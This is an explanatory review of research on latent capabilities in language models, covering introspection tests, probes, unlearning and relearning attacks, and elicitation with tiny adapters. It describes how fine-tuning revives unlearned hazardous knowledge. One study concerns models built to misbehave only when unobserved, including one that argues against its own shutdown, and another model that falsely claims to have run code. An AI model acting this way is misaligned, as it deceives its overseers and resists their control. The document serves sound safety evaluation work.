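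In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection. An experiment with only injection and control trials can't show whether a model detects that someone altered its activations or only that its state is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart.

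This is a serious problem for the claim that the models inspect their own states, but less so for the claim that they have a latent capability. The second claim requires only that, in the conditions tested, Gemma can tell an unusual internal state from an ordinary one far more often than its default answers show.

### Latent since when?

The pretrained-only version of Gemma3-27B could not detect injected thoughts. It reported an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials. Lindsey had also found no net ability to detect them in the pretrained-only models he tested.

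OLMo-3.1-32B helps show when the ability appears, because its developers released the weights from each stage of training. The model produced many false positives after both pretraining and SFT. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), false positives fell to nearly zero, while the model still detected some injections. DPO shows a model pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

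The researchers reproduced this step with a LoRA and 5,000 general-purpose preference pairs. The detection rate minus the false positive rate rose from −11.5 points before the training to +14.4 after it. Training on only the better answer from each pair gave −13.5, and shuffling which answer counted as better gave about zero. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, and pairs from the multilingual part of the data alone worked as well as the full mixture. The model evidently did not learn to detect injections from examples of detection.

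The internal evidence suggests that DPO created at least part of the mechanism behind this ability, rather than just eliciting an ability left over from pretraining. The gates' characteristic pattern, high activity without an injection and low activity with one, is much weaker in the pretrained-only Gemma, and the researchers conclude that post-training developed the mechanism. The ability to detect most injections is latent in the finished model, where one vector brings it out, but this doesn't show that it was latent after pretraining, so describing a capability as latent requires specifying the stage of training.

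A claim about a model's ability to introspect has to specify how the model was asked. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the model's activations on one of them, and asked which one it was. The pretrained-only model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The task doesn't require the model to judge when to answer "no", which may be why post-training was unnecessary. Accuracy also depended on which layer was altered, dropping from 89.6% at layer 0 to 37.7% at layer 6.

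### A signal that fades before the output

In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, adding an explanatory document to the prompt had much of the effect that the trained vector had in Gemma. The researchers traced the signal through the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-predicting step to the hidden state at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

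The concept was injected in layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injection and control trials appeared around layer 48 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The difference then dropped in the last few layers, as it also did in two larger models.

The document's effect is unlikely to come entirely from teaching the model about its own workings, because the model also beat chance with prompts that explained nothing about them. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning any mechanism, the model averaged 68% accuracy across injection and control trials, against 50% for chance. Adding meaningless filler text of the same length as the document raised this to 84%, the best result of all 24 combinations of question and document.

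The vaguer question may be easier, though. Injecting a concept makes it more prominent in the model's state, so the model could answer correctly without detecting an intervention, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge. In their control tests, injections barely affected answers to plain factual questions, but on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they moved the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With the explanatory document, the rise on the injection question was 39.1 points, but the difference is too small to rule out general uncertainty as a contributor.

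The cause of the late drop is also unclear. Post-training may have discouraged claims of self-awareness, such claims may be improbable continuations of ordinary text, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Gates like those in Gemma could plausibly cause the drop in Qwen, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not look for them.

### Decodable information and usable information

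The logit lens is one way to find information that is missing from a model's output. A more common way is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but this does not by itself show that a small change to the model would be enough to make it use the property.

Rubin and colleagues' results give reason for caution about treating information a probe can decode as an ability the model already has. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe could find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as the probe's, so in this case the decodable information did come before the ability. But a probe also reached 37.2% on a network with random weights. Any disturbance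 leaves traces as it passes through a network, and a probe can learn to read them, so part of the skill comes from the probe's own training.

The same caution applies outside introspection. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent what a user's request calls for: information from outside, further processing, or an action that changes something in the world. Probes on four models identified all three needs correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did substantially worse when classifying the same requests in words. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given only four examples. Some of the gap may exist because the probes had more data for learning the labelling rules, which include conventions such as judging a request by its literal verb.

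Information can affect a model's actions without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected Qwen2.5-32B with a direction that earlier researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. The model then chose to delete a user's photographs over turning on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under a "sadness" direction. A probe could tell the two states apart almost perfectly. Yet when asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of the 2,880 trials with an injection.

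Ferrara then trained a rank-16 LoRA to report the injected state in two smaller models. It was right on all 40 held-out tasks, but those tasks used the same states as the training tasks. When Ferrara trained an adapter on some states and tested it on others, it labeled many of the new states "nothing" and gave most of the rest the label of a similar state from training. The adapter had apparently learned which label went with which state. This is closer to teaching than the Gemma result, where the improvement carried over to new concepts.

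The most direct attempt to make a model act on decodable information failed. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small model (25.7 million parameters) that answers questions about cause and effect. Given data on two quantities, it has to predict what happens to one if somebody sets the other. In some problems, a hidden common cause makes the correlation misleading. The model's answers still follow the correlation, even though a probe can recover the true causal structure from its hidden states. Xun archived the criteria for success before collecting the data.

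Xun replaced the hidden states at one site in the model with states from a matching run in which the suppression was absent. This restored 89% of the missing behaviour on the 48 of 608 problems that met the test's conditions. A practical method would have to work from the suppressed run alone, but this one needs the matching run, which already contains the desired behaviour.

Xun therefore tried adding a vector at the same site. The aim was to reduce the model's constant pull towards the misleading answer to 0.08 or less, and ideally to zero. The pull fell from 0.382 to 0.311 with the vector at half strength, and to only 0.264 at full strength. The answers also became less responsive to the true size of the effect. Computing a separate vector for each problem worked hardly better than using one fixed vector. An earlier version of the method included a detector to decide when to intervene,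 but it never activated in the 2,400 answers that needed it.

This result comes from one tiny model, and Xun tested only two doses. The vectors were differences between hidden states and were not trained, so a trained adapter might still work. The failure does show that finding information in a model, and even the place where it affects behaviour, may not be enough to make the model use it.

Decoding information from a model therefore doesn't show that the model can use it, because the probe is doing the task. The case for a latent capability in Gemma is stronger because the model itself answered correctly about concepts it had not been trained on. It did so after a change that could not have given it information about which trials contained an injection.

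## Hidden knowledge versus removed knowledge

Training that restores an ability may also have taught part of it. For facts, researchers can largely rule this out by training a model on some facts and testing it on unrelated ones. They developed this test to study unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, such as private information or material that could help someone build a weapon. An unlearned model that answers wrongly may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it.

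### The split-facts test

Suppose a researcher invents 1,000 lighthouses, gives each one a random opening year, and trains a model on the list. The model then picks the right year from four options 80% of the time. After unlearning, it scores 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researcher then retrains it on 800 of the facts and tests it on the other 200. Because the years are random, the 800 facts give no clue about the other 200. If accuracy on those 200 rises to 70%, the missing years must still have been in the model's weights.

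This reasoning fails if retraining on the 800 facts raises the score on the other 200 without recovering stored knowledge. The unlearned model might have lost marks for writing out a year when the scoring program expected a letter, and retraining would teach it the format. If the researcher made most of the wrong options by adding a few years to the right one, the model could learn to pick the earliest year. Two questions about the same lighthouse, one in each group, would leak an answer. The researcher can check for all of these flaws by training a second model, which has never seen any of the facts, on the same 800. If its score on the 200 also rises, some of the first model's gain did not come from stored knowledge.

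Some real tests have such flaws. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on a widely used set of four-option biology questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions about fictitious authors and tested it on other questions from the same set. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though Phi-1.5 was released before the fictitious authors were invented and so could not have learned about them earlier.

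### What came back after unlearning

Deeb and Roger introduced this use of the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories with little in common, questions from WMDP, and birth years of invented people. WMDP is a set of exam-style questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, mostly in biology and computer security. The model had learned the first three sets in pretraining, but the researchers had to train it on the birth years. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157.

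They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text worse and other text as well as before. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, disturbs the model's hidden states when the prompt concerns the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. To measure what came back, Deeb and Roger used

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

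For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so it differs from the share of lost accuracy regained. In the lighthouse example, if the original model still scores 80% after retraining, the recovery rate is 70/80, or 88%, but the unlearned model has regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, or 80%. A model that retained none of the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31%.

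Retraining recovered most of the invented birth years after RMU, but the recovery rate after the other two methods was under 35%, not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to erase, so a test that first inserts the facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is. Similarly, suppression created by planting a password lock may be easier to undo than suppression that arises in other ways.

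The birth years are also the only set for which Deeb and Roger report a comparison with a model that had never seen the facts. That model reached at most 31.2% after retraining, even in the best of several attempts, so the questions leaked very little. High recovery after RMU on this set is therefore the cleanest evidence for hidden knowledge. On the other sets, the conclusion depends on how carefully the researchers removed related questions. They filtered WMDP strictly, keeping only 785 of 3,260 questions. Small mistakes can affect the result. In an earlier version, a few of the invented names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the information after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of it after two of the methods.

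A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) split WMDP questions into two groups. Retraining on the first group gave a recovery rate of 0.95 on the second, but retraining on the second gave only 0.26 on the first. Using running text instead of multiple-choice questions raised the 0.26 to 0.66. Someone who saw only the 0.26 would have concluded that most of the first group was gone.

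The scoring method can also change whether knowledge appears hidden or removed. Feng and colleagues scored unlearned models by the probability the models gave to each answer's letter, and retraining restored accuracy to roughly its original level. When they used the probability of the answer's full text, accuracy recovered much less for one of the two unlearning methods.

### What the retraining supplies

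If retraining restores a model's accuracy without supplying the test facts, it must be helping the model use knowledge it still has. The retraining data can even be about a different subject. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on WMDP's computer-security material brought back its biology knowledge, and vice versa. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that retrained a model on just five examples from material it was supposed to keep. Five examples can't teach the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, yet accuracy on WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% the model scored before unlearning.

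In the experiments of *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with a sentence structure similar to that of the unlearned material revived it more effectively than text on the same topic. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests that this is because a model can learn a fact through one form of request and separately learn to retrieve facts through another. Even a small amount of training on the second form improved retrieval of facts that had never appeared in that form during training.

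Fine-tuning recovers much less from an ordinary model that gets facts wrong. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested whether a model could match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, with their numerical identifiers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the pairs, then tested it on 379 others that it had previously got wrong. Only 22 of these (5.8%) became correct at any point in 20 passes through the training data. The identifiers are long numbers, so the 22 were probably not lucky guesses. For the rest, the model either lacked the fact or held it in a form that this training couldn't reach.

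### Unlearning that survives retraining

Newer methods do better on the split-facts test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed that a model's hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along most others. Earlier unlearning methods mainly change the dominant directions, and retraining quickly reverses those changes. Xiao and colleagues therefore targeted the other directions, and combined this with a related technique from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025).

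Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on WMDP's computer-security questions before unlearning. RMU cut this to 28.7%, and retraining on the other facts raised it to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the lost accuracy. The best combined method cut the score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it to only 31.6%, recovering 18% of the loss. Some of that smaller gain could come from learning the question format. Comparison with a model that never saw the material would settle this, but no such model was available for Llama's pretraining data.

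Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, used elicitation as a step in removal. They trained a LoRA on the unwanted material so that the model would readily show it, computed the unlearning update with the adapter in place, and then discarded the adapter. Unlearning was less robust without the adapter. After retraining on separate examples, the remaining drop in the probability of the correct answer was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with five common methods. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five unlearned topics brought back only 3 of 60 answers on the other three after 200 steps, and 9 after 1,000.

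These methods may have removed the knowledge or only hidden it better. Sondej and colleagues tuned every method in their comparison to withstand the retraining attack, so good results against that attack are partly due to the tuning. They also tested an attacker who knew how their method worked, but this attacker did no better.

### Models that never saw the material

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents that might contain hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained the finished models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still had not caught up with the unfiltered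 ones by the end, so catching up would take more training than this. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

A milder attack distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopaedia articles. A model protected by circuit breaking, which also made some password-locked models harder to unlock, soon began answering the biology questions again, but the filtered models did not improve. The articles contained hardly any of the relevant biology, so only the circuit-broken model can have had much knowledge to recover.

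The amount of retraining a model needs to regain knowledge is evidence of whether that knowledge was hidden or removed, but Deeb and Roger point out that it lacks a baseline. If a model regains its knowledge after 500 examples, we can't tell from that number alone whether the examples taught the knowledge or the model still had it. Some methods also slow down fine-tuning in general without removing anything. A filtered model provides the baseline, because it shows how much training the same knowledge takes when it is new to the model.

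Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They measured how much biology text each model needed to predict biology as well as a model trained on everything. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. The model trained on everything had seen roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the most strictly filtered model needed about two thirds of that amount and the unlearned model about a tenth. The models were small, and predicting text well is not quite the same as answering questions, but the sevenfold difference between those two models is hard to explain unless RMU left most of the biology in place.

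### Knowledge in a removable part

A company that relies on filtering has to train two models if it wants to offer virology to approved laboratories and withhold it from everyone else. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead train one model, adding a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules are active and always learn from it, the shared weights learn from it only some of the time, and the other modules stay off. To withhold virology, the developer switches off the virology modules.

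Roland and colleagues tested this on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With a module off, the model performed close to one trained on filtered data and was about as hard to retrain on the missing subject. An unlearning method looked effective on an 800-million-parameter model, but about half a million tokens of retraining reversed most of the unlearning. That is a small amount, and they expect much more retraining to partly restore the subject even in a filtered model.

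Roland and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each subject on top of a frozen model that had not been trained on the restricted text. The adapters worked nearly as well as the built-in modules, but they did so by adding knowledge rather than eliciting knowledge already in the model.

The built-in modules did have an advantage when half of the training text had no subject label. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the shared weights learn from it. With modules, much of that learning still happened in the virology module, probably because that module was already specialised in the subject. This matters because no filter catches everything in real training data.

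### Why skills are harder to test

The split-facts test works only with facts that are independent of one another, and skills don't divide into independent parts. A model that learns long multiplication from 800 problems should be able to solve another 200, so its success on those 200 doesn't show what it could do before training. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason, and they note that it would be hard to split the ability to write code into two unrelated halves.

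Skills also overlap with one another. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and left out three of the 48 topics, including deadlines. The model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because predicting them mostly takes ordinary English. Filtering removed facts about hazardous biology from O'Brien and colleagues' models, but the models could still read a passage in the prompt and use it to answer questions on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, because these don't require precise knowledge.

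Relearning speed can still be informative about a skill if there is a suitable model for comparison. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were almost identical on both Korean and English text. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A model trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model had no such advantage. The results were similar for multiplication and division in models that had kept addition and subtraction.

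The fast learner's weights must have held something useful for Korean that its outputs did not show. But fast relearning is weaker evidence than a recovered fact. A fact that the retraining data never mentioned was either in the weights or not, while a model that relearns a skill quickly may have kept all of it or only the parts that take longest to learn. The comparison also requires a second model that matches the first in everything except the skill, and producing one for a large commercial model would mean repeating all of pretraining.

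## How few trained parameters are enough

Researchers can test cleanly for hidden facts because one fact doesn't help a model infer another. Skills need a different test, and one option is to train an adapter too small to store the skill. An ordinary LoRA is too large for this, but ten numbers can't store a method for solving algebra problems. If training ten numbers makes a model much better at algebra, nearly everything it now uses must come from its frozen weights. The smaller the update needed to reach a given performance, the more of that performance the base model must have supplied.

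If a small adapter succeeds, the task requires no more trained parameters than the adapter has. If it fails, the task doesn't necessarily require more, because the adapter's parameters may have been in the wrong place or poorly trained. Both this reasoning and any figure for the gap recovered depend on an accurate score for the untrained model.

### Training parameters picked at random

The most direct test is in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, where researchers trained randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. They chose at random because the positions of hand-picked parameters could carry information about the task. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained-only model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

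As the number of trained parameters grows, the share of the gap recovered rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, following a logistic curve. The reported figures imply that recovering 95% of the gap takes roughly a hundred times as many parameters as recovering half of it. The same kind of curve fitted the results for different subjects, task formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. The researchers suggest that each trained parameter helps to encode a way of reaching knowledge the model already has. On this view, the update can be small, but it would be useless without that knowledge.

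Some of the first 50% may come only from learning the format, for which a few dozen trained parameters might well be enough. The experiment would also be more convincing with a control model known to lack the ability, like the filtered models in the unlearning studies.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, added such controls. They studied behaviours instead of capabilities: things that any of their models could do, but that only some tended to do. They trained a random fraction p of an adapter's parameters, usually for 100 steps, on blatant examples of the behaviour. Another language model then graded how strongly the behaviour appeared in answers to new prompts. They divided this grade by the grade after training all the parameters:

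recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p / score after training everything

The first experiment used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each built to misbehave only when the prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One ignored risks in the user's plans, for example, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, did not distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls, but training 5% of the parameters did so for all five behaviours. Neither model learned anything when too few parameters were trained, and the difference disappeared when too many were trained because the control learned the behaviour too.

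The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This fits the idea that the model already tended to make such claims. But developers usually train models not to recommend drugs or abuse users, and that training may have made the other two behaviours slow to appear. In a fairer comparison, Gemma3-27B learned to express distress, which it is known to do in long conversations, with fewer trained parameters than it needed to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

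Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. Their fractions also represent many parameters, since 5% of an adapter for a model of this size can be millions. Other researchers have reported large gains in mathematics from training just 13 parameters. How many parameters count as "few" therefore depends on where they are in the model, how they are trained and what the task is. A parameter count is most informative when compared with the count for a control that went through the same procedure.

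### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in Llama-3 8B. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a much smaller adapter that builds on LoRA-XS.

Both methods start from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix W as a sum of simple operations. Each operation reads how far the input points in one direction, multiplies that by a strength, and writes the result along one output direction. Keeping only the r strongest operations gives the approximation

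W ≈ UΣVᵀ

where V contains the input directions, Σ the strengths and U the output directions. LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains a small matrix R, with r rows and r columns, in the middle:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

R mixes the operations. For instance, it can send what the first input direction picks up to the second output direction. The number of trained parameters per matrix falls from thousands to r², or one when r = 1.

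TinyLoRA goes further by not training R directly. It builds R from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u, each the same size as R, and trains only the amount of each:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

If u = 1, the engineer draws one random pattern for mixing the strongest operations, and training sets only how much of it to add or subtract. Several weight matrices can also share the same numbers v₁ to v_u, which is called weight tying. With n layers, m adapted matrices per layer, and groups of t matrices sharing their numbers, the number of trained parameters is nmu/t. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one number per matrix makes 196. Weight tying can reduce this to 13, or to one for the whole model.

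The design resembles the random sliders that Aghajanyan and colleagues used to measure intrinsic dimension, except that each slider here acts through the operations the matrix already performs most strongly. Morris and colleagues found that it worked best with r = 2 and that keeping more operations made results worse, perhaps because more operations are harder to control with so few trained numbers. For a fixed total of trained numbers, giving each matrix more of its own worked better than sharing them across many matrices.

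### What thirteen parameters achieved

The first test used GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 of these with RL. They sampled four answers to each problem and rewarded only those with exactly the right result. They measured a score of 76% before training. Training one parameter added about 4 points, and training 13 brought the score to 91%. In the 16-bit format they used, 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes.

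They then trained on 8,523 harder problems and averaged the results over six mathematics tests. With 196 parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2, compared with 40.3 for no training and 55.2 for training every weight. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(53.2 − 40.3) / (55.2 − 40.3) = 12.9 / 14.9 = 87%

The same calculation for other rows of their results gives the shares in this table.

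| Model | Parameters trained | Average score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | none | 32.7 | 0% |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | all | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 40.3 | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | all | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | none | 37.2 | 0% |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | all | 59.5 | 100% |

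Just over half of the 12.9-point gain in the average comes from two of the six tests, the ones from the AMC and AIME competitions, which have only 40 and 30 problems.

### The untrained score

Morris and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the results behind the table above. They note that they took the "none" and "all" rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of RL on open models. The numbers match that study exactly, but Zeng and colleagues tested the pretrained-only Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas TinyLoRA adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has also had extensive post-training. The 87% therefore combines end points from one model with a middle point from another, and some of the apparent gain from 196 parameters comes from Qwen's own post-training.

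Most of the performance seen after training could already have been present in the untrained model, though it is hard to say exactly how much. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the untrained Instruct model 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.6% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The untrained model apparently did just as well in its developers' tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of whether Qwen had seen its test problems before, separately measured the untrained Instruct model at 73.7% on MATH-500.

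On MATH-500 alone, 196 parameters appear to recover 88% of the gap if the starting score is the borrowed 64.6%, but only 64% if it is 73.7%. For 13 parameters, the same change lowers the share from 74% to 20%. These revised figures are rough because the fully trained score of 78.2% still comes from the pretrained-only model and the laboratories used different test set-ups. The mathematics model in the table seems to be a fairer comparison because its name matches the model that Zeng and colleagues tested. On that model, 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the gap, and it took 392, still a small number, to recover 70%.

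The rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K needs a different explanation, because Morris and colleagues seem to have measured both scores on the same model. Qwen's developers got 91.6% from that model without further training. The 76% therefore probably reflects the prompt, the sampling settings or how the scoring program extracted answers. If so, the 13 parameters did elicit something, but a better prompt or scoring program might have produced much of the same gain.

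Answer format can account for a large part of a gain from RL. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examined models from the SimpleRL releases that had trained on mathematics and then improved on general knowledge and science questions. Scoring programs often look first for an answer inside a box, a notation from mathematical typesetting. The study compared the gains reported by these programs with the gains measured when all answers were read by a single fixed method. Format made up 82% of the reported gain across four pairs of untrained and trained models with 7 billion parameters, but 2.1% in one pair with 32 billion parameters. Two gains of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how much comes from format. The share also depended on the prompt and the scoring program, so neither figure can be applied to TinyLoRA.

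### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues also trained adapters of the same sizes with SFT, which teaches the model to copy worked solutions. With 13 parameters, RL reached 91% on GSM8K and SFT reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters.

They attribute the difference to what the adapter has to learn under each method. A worked solution contains the reasoning the model needs, but also the writer's choice of words, layout and order of steps. SFT trains the model to predict every token, without separating the useful parts from the rest. In RL, the only new information is which of the model's own answers were right. With four answers per problem, each marked right or wrong, that is at most four bits per problem in each pass. Features that lead to right answers are rewarded consistently,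 while the effects of irrelevant ones average out as the model samples new answers.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already store the knowledge it needs to solve the problems, so training may only have to change its style, in particular by making its solutions longer. In their runs, models with larger adapters tended to produce longer answers and earn higher rewards.

The untrained model's score, however, complicates the comparison between RL and SFT. If a different prompt or scoring method can raise that score from 76% to about 91%, RL has an obvious advantage, because it rewards exactly the answers that the scoring program accepts. SFT on solutions the model didn't write may push it towards a style that suits it less well. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that password-locked models recovered better when trained on the original strong model's explanations than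 on reference ones.

A more recent experiment suggests that the source of the training text matters more than how much information it carries. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B with RL. They then used this model to teach a copy of the base model with a TinyLoRA adapter. The copy wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every token. This technique, on-policy distillation, provides far more information per answer than a single mark of right or wrong. Even so, it earned about 10% higher rewards on mathematics than training the TinyLoRA adapter directly with RL for the same number of steps. A tiny adapter can evidently use detailed guidance on text the model would write itself. Morris and colleagues had already noted that SFT might behave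 differently if it used the model's own outputs.

A similar result holds with very little data. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took four models that had improved through RL and trained a rank-32 LoRA on each base model to imitate its improved version. With just 100 randomly chosen training problems, the LoRAs matched the improved models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 in all four cases. The evidence for elicitation here is the small number of problems, not the size of the update.

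Zhu and colleagues also tested TinyLoRA on programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. Across these tasks and mathematics, the small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. These percentages are based on total scores, and the share of the improvement from training would be lower.

Their main aim was to prove that the improvement would carry over to new problems. Leaving out some small terms, with 95% confidence

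accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the length of the compressed update in bits and m is the number of training problems. The penalty is small when the update is short and the training set is large, because a short update has no room to memorise many separate answers. Zhu and colleagues rounded each trained number to one of five levels to shorten it further. In all four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy.

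They interpret this as showing that training gave the model new capabilities that generalise. Morris and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from the same kind of adapter, that the model already had the knowledge. The guarantee is compatible with both interpretations, since it rules out memorisation of the training answers but doesn't depend on what the base model's weights contained. Because the update is short, elicitation is the more likely explanation for most of the gain. Part of the gain may again come from learning the answer format, since the general knowledge questions counted only boxed answers as correct and the database task required the query to appear between particular markers.

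### Why Qwen needs fewer than Llama

In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five parameters, Llama barely improved. With 500 it reached 85% on GSM8K. (The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* puts an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 84.5%, so Llama too may mainly have been climbing back to a score it could reach without training.)

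One possible reason is contamination, meaning that Qwen saw the test problems or very similar ones during pretraining. A small update could then elicit the ability to recall solutions rather than the ability to work them out, and the test results would be weak evidence of how the model would do on new problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for memorisation by cutting off the ends of problems. A model that answers correctly without the whole question may have been trained on it. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 20.7%, compared with 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But Qwen's accuracy on complete problems was also about twice Llama's, and both models kept roughly a quarter of their full accuracy. Some answers must be guessable from the start of the question, so this comparison doesn't show that the Qwen model TinyLoRA used had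 memorised more than Llama.

The sign of memorisation is clearer in the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept 39% of its accuracy when the MATH-500 problems were shortened. When problems from the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, were shortened, its accuracy fell from 3.5% to 0.4%. The AIME problems are much harder, though, and there are only 30 of them.

Qwen's developers tried to keep test problems out of the training data. They report removing any training text that shared at least 13 tokens, in the same order, with a test item, if the shared tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter text. A reworded problem, or the same problem with different numbers, could get through this filter.

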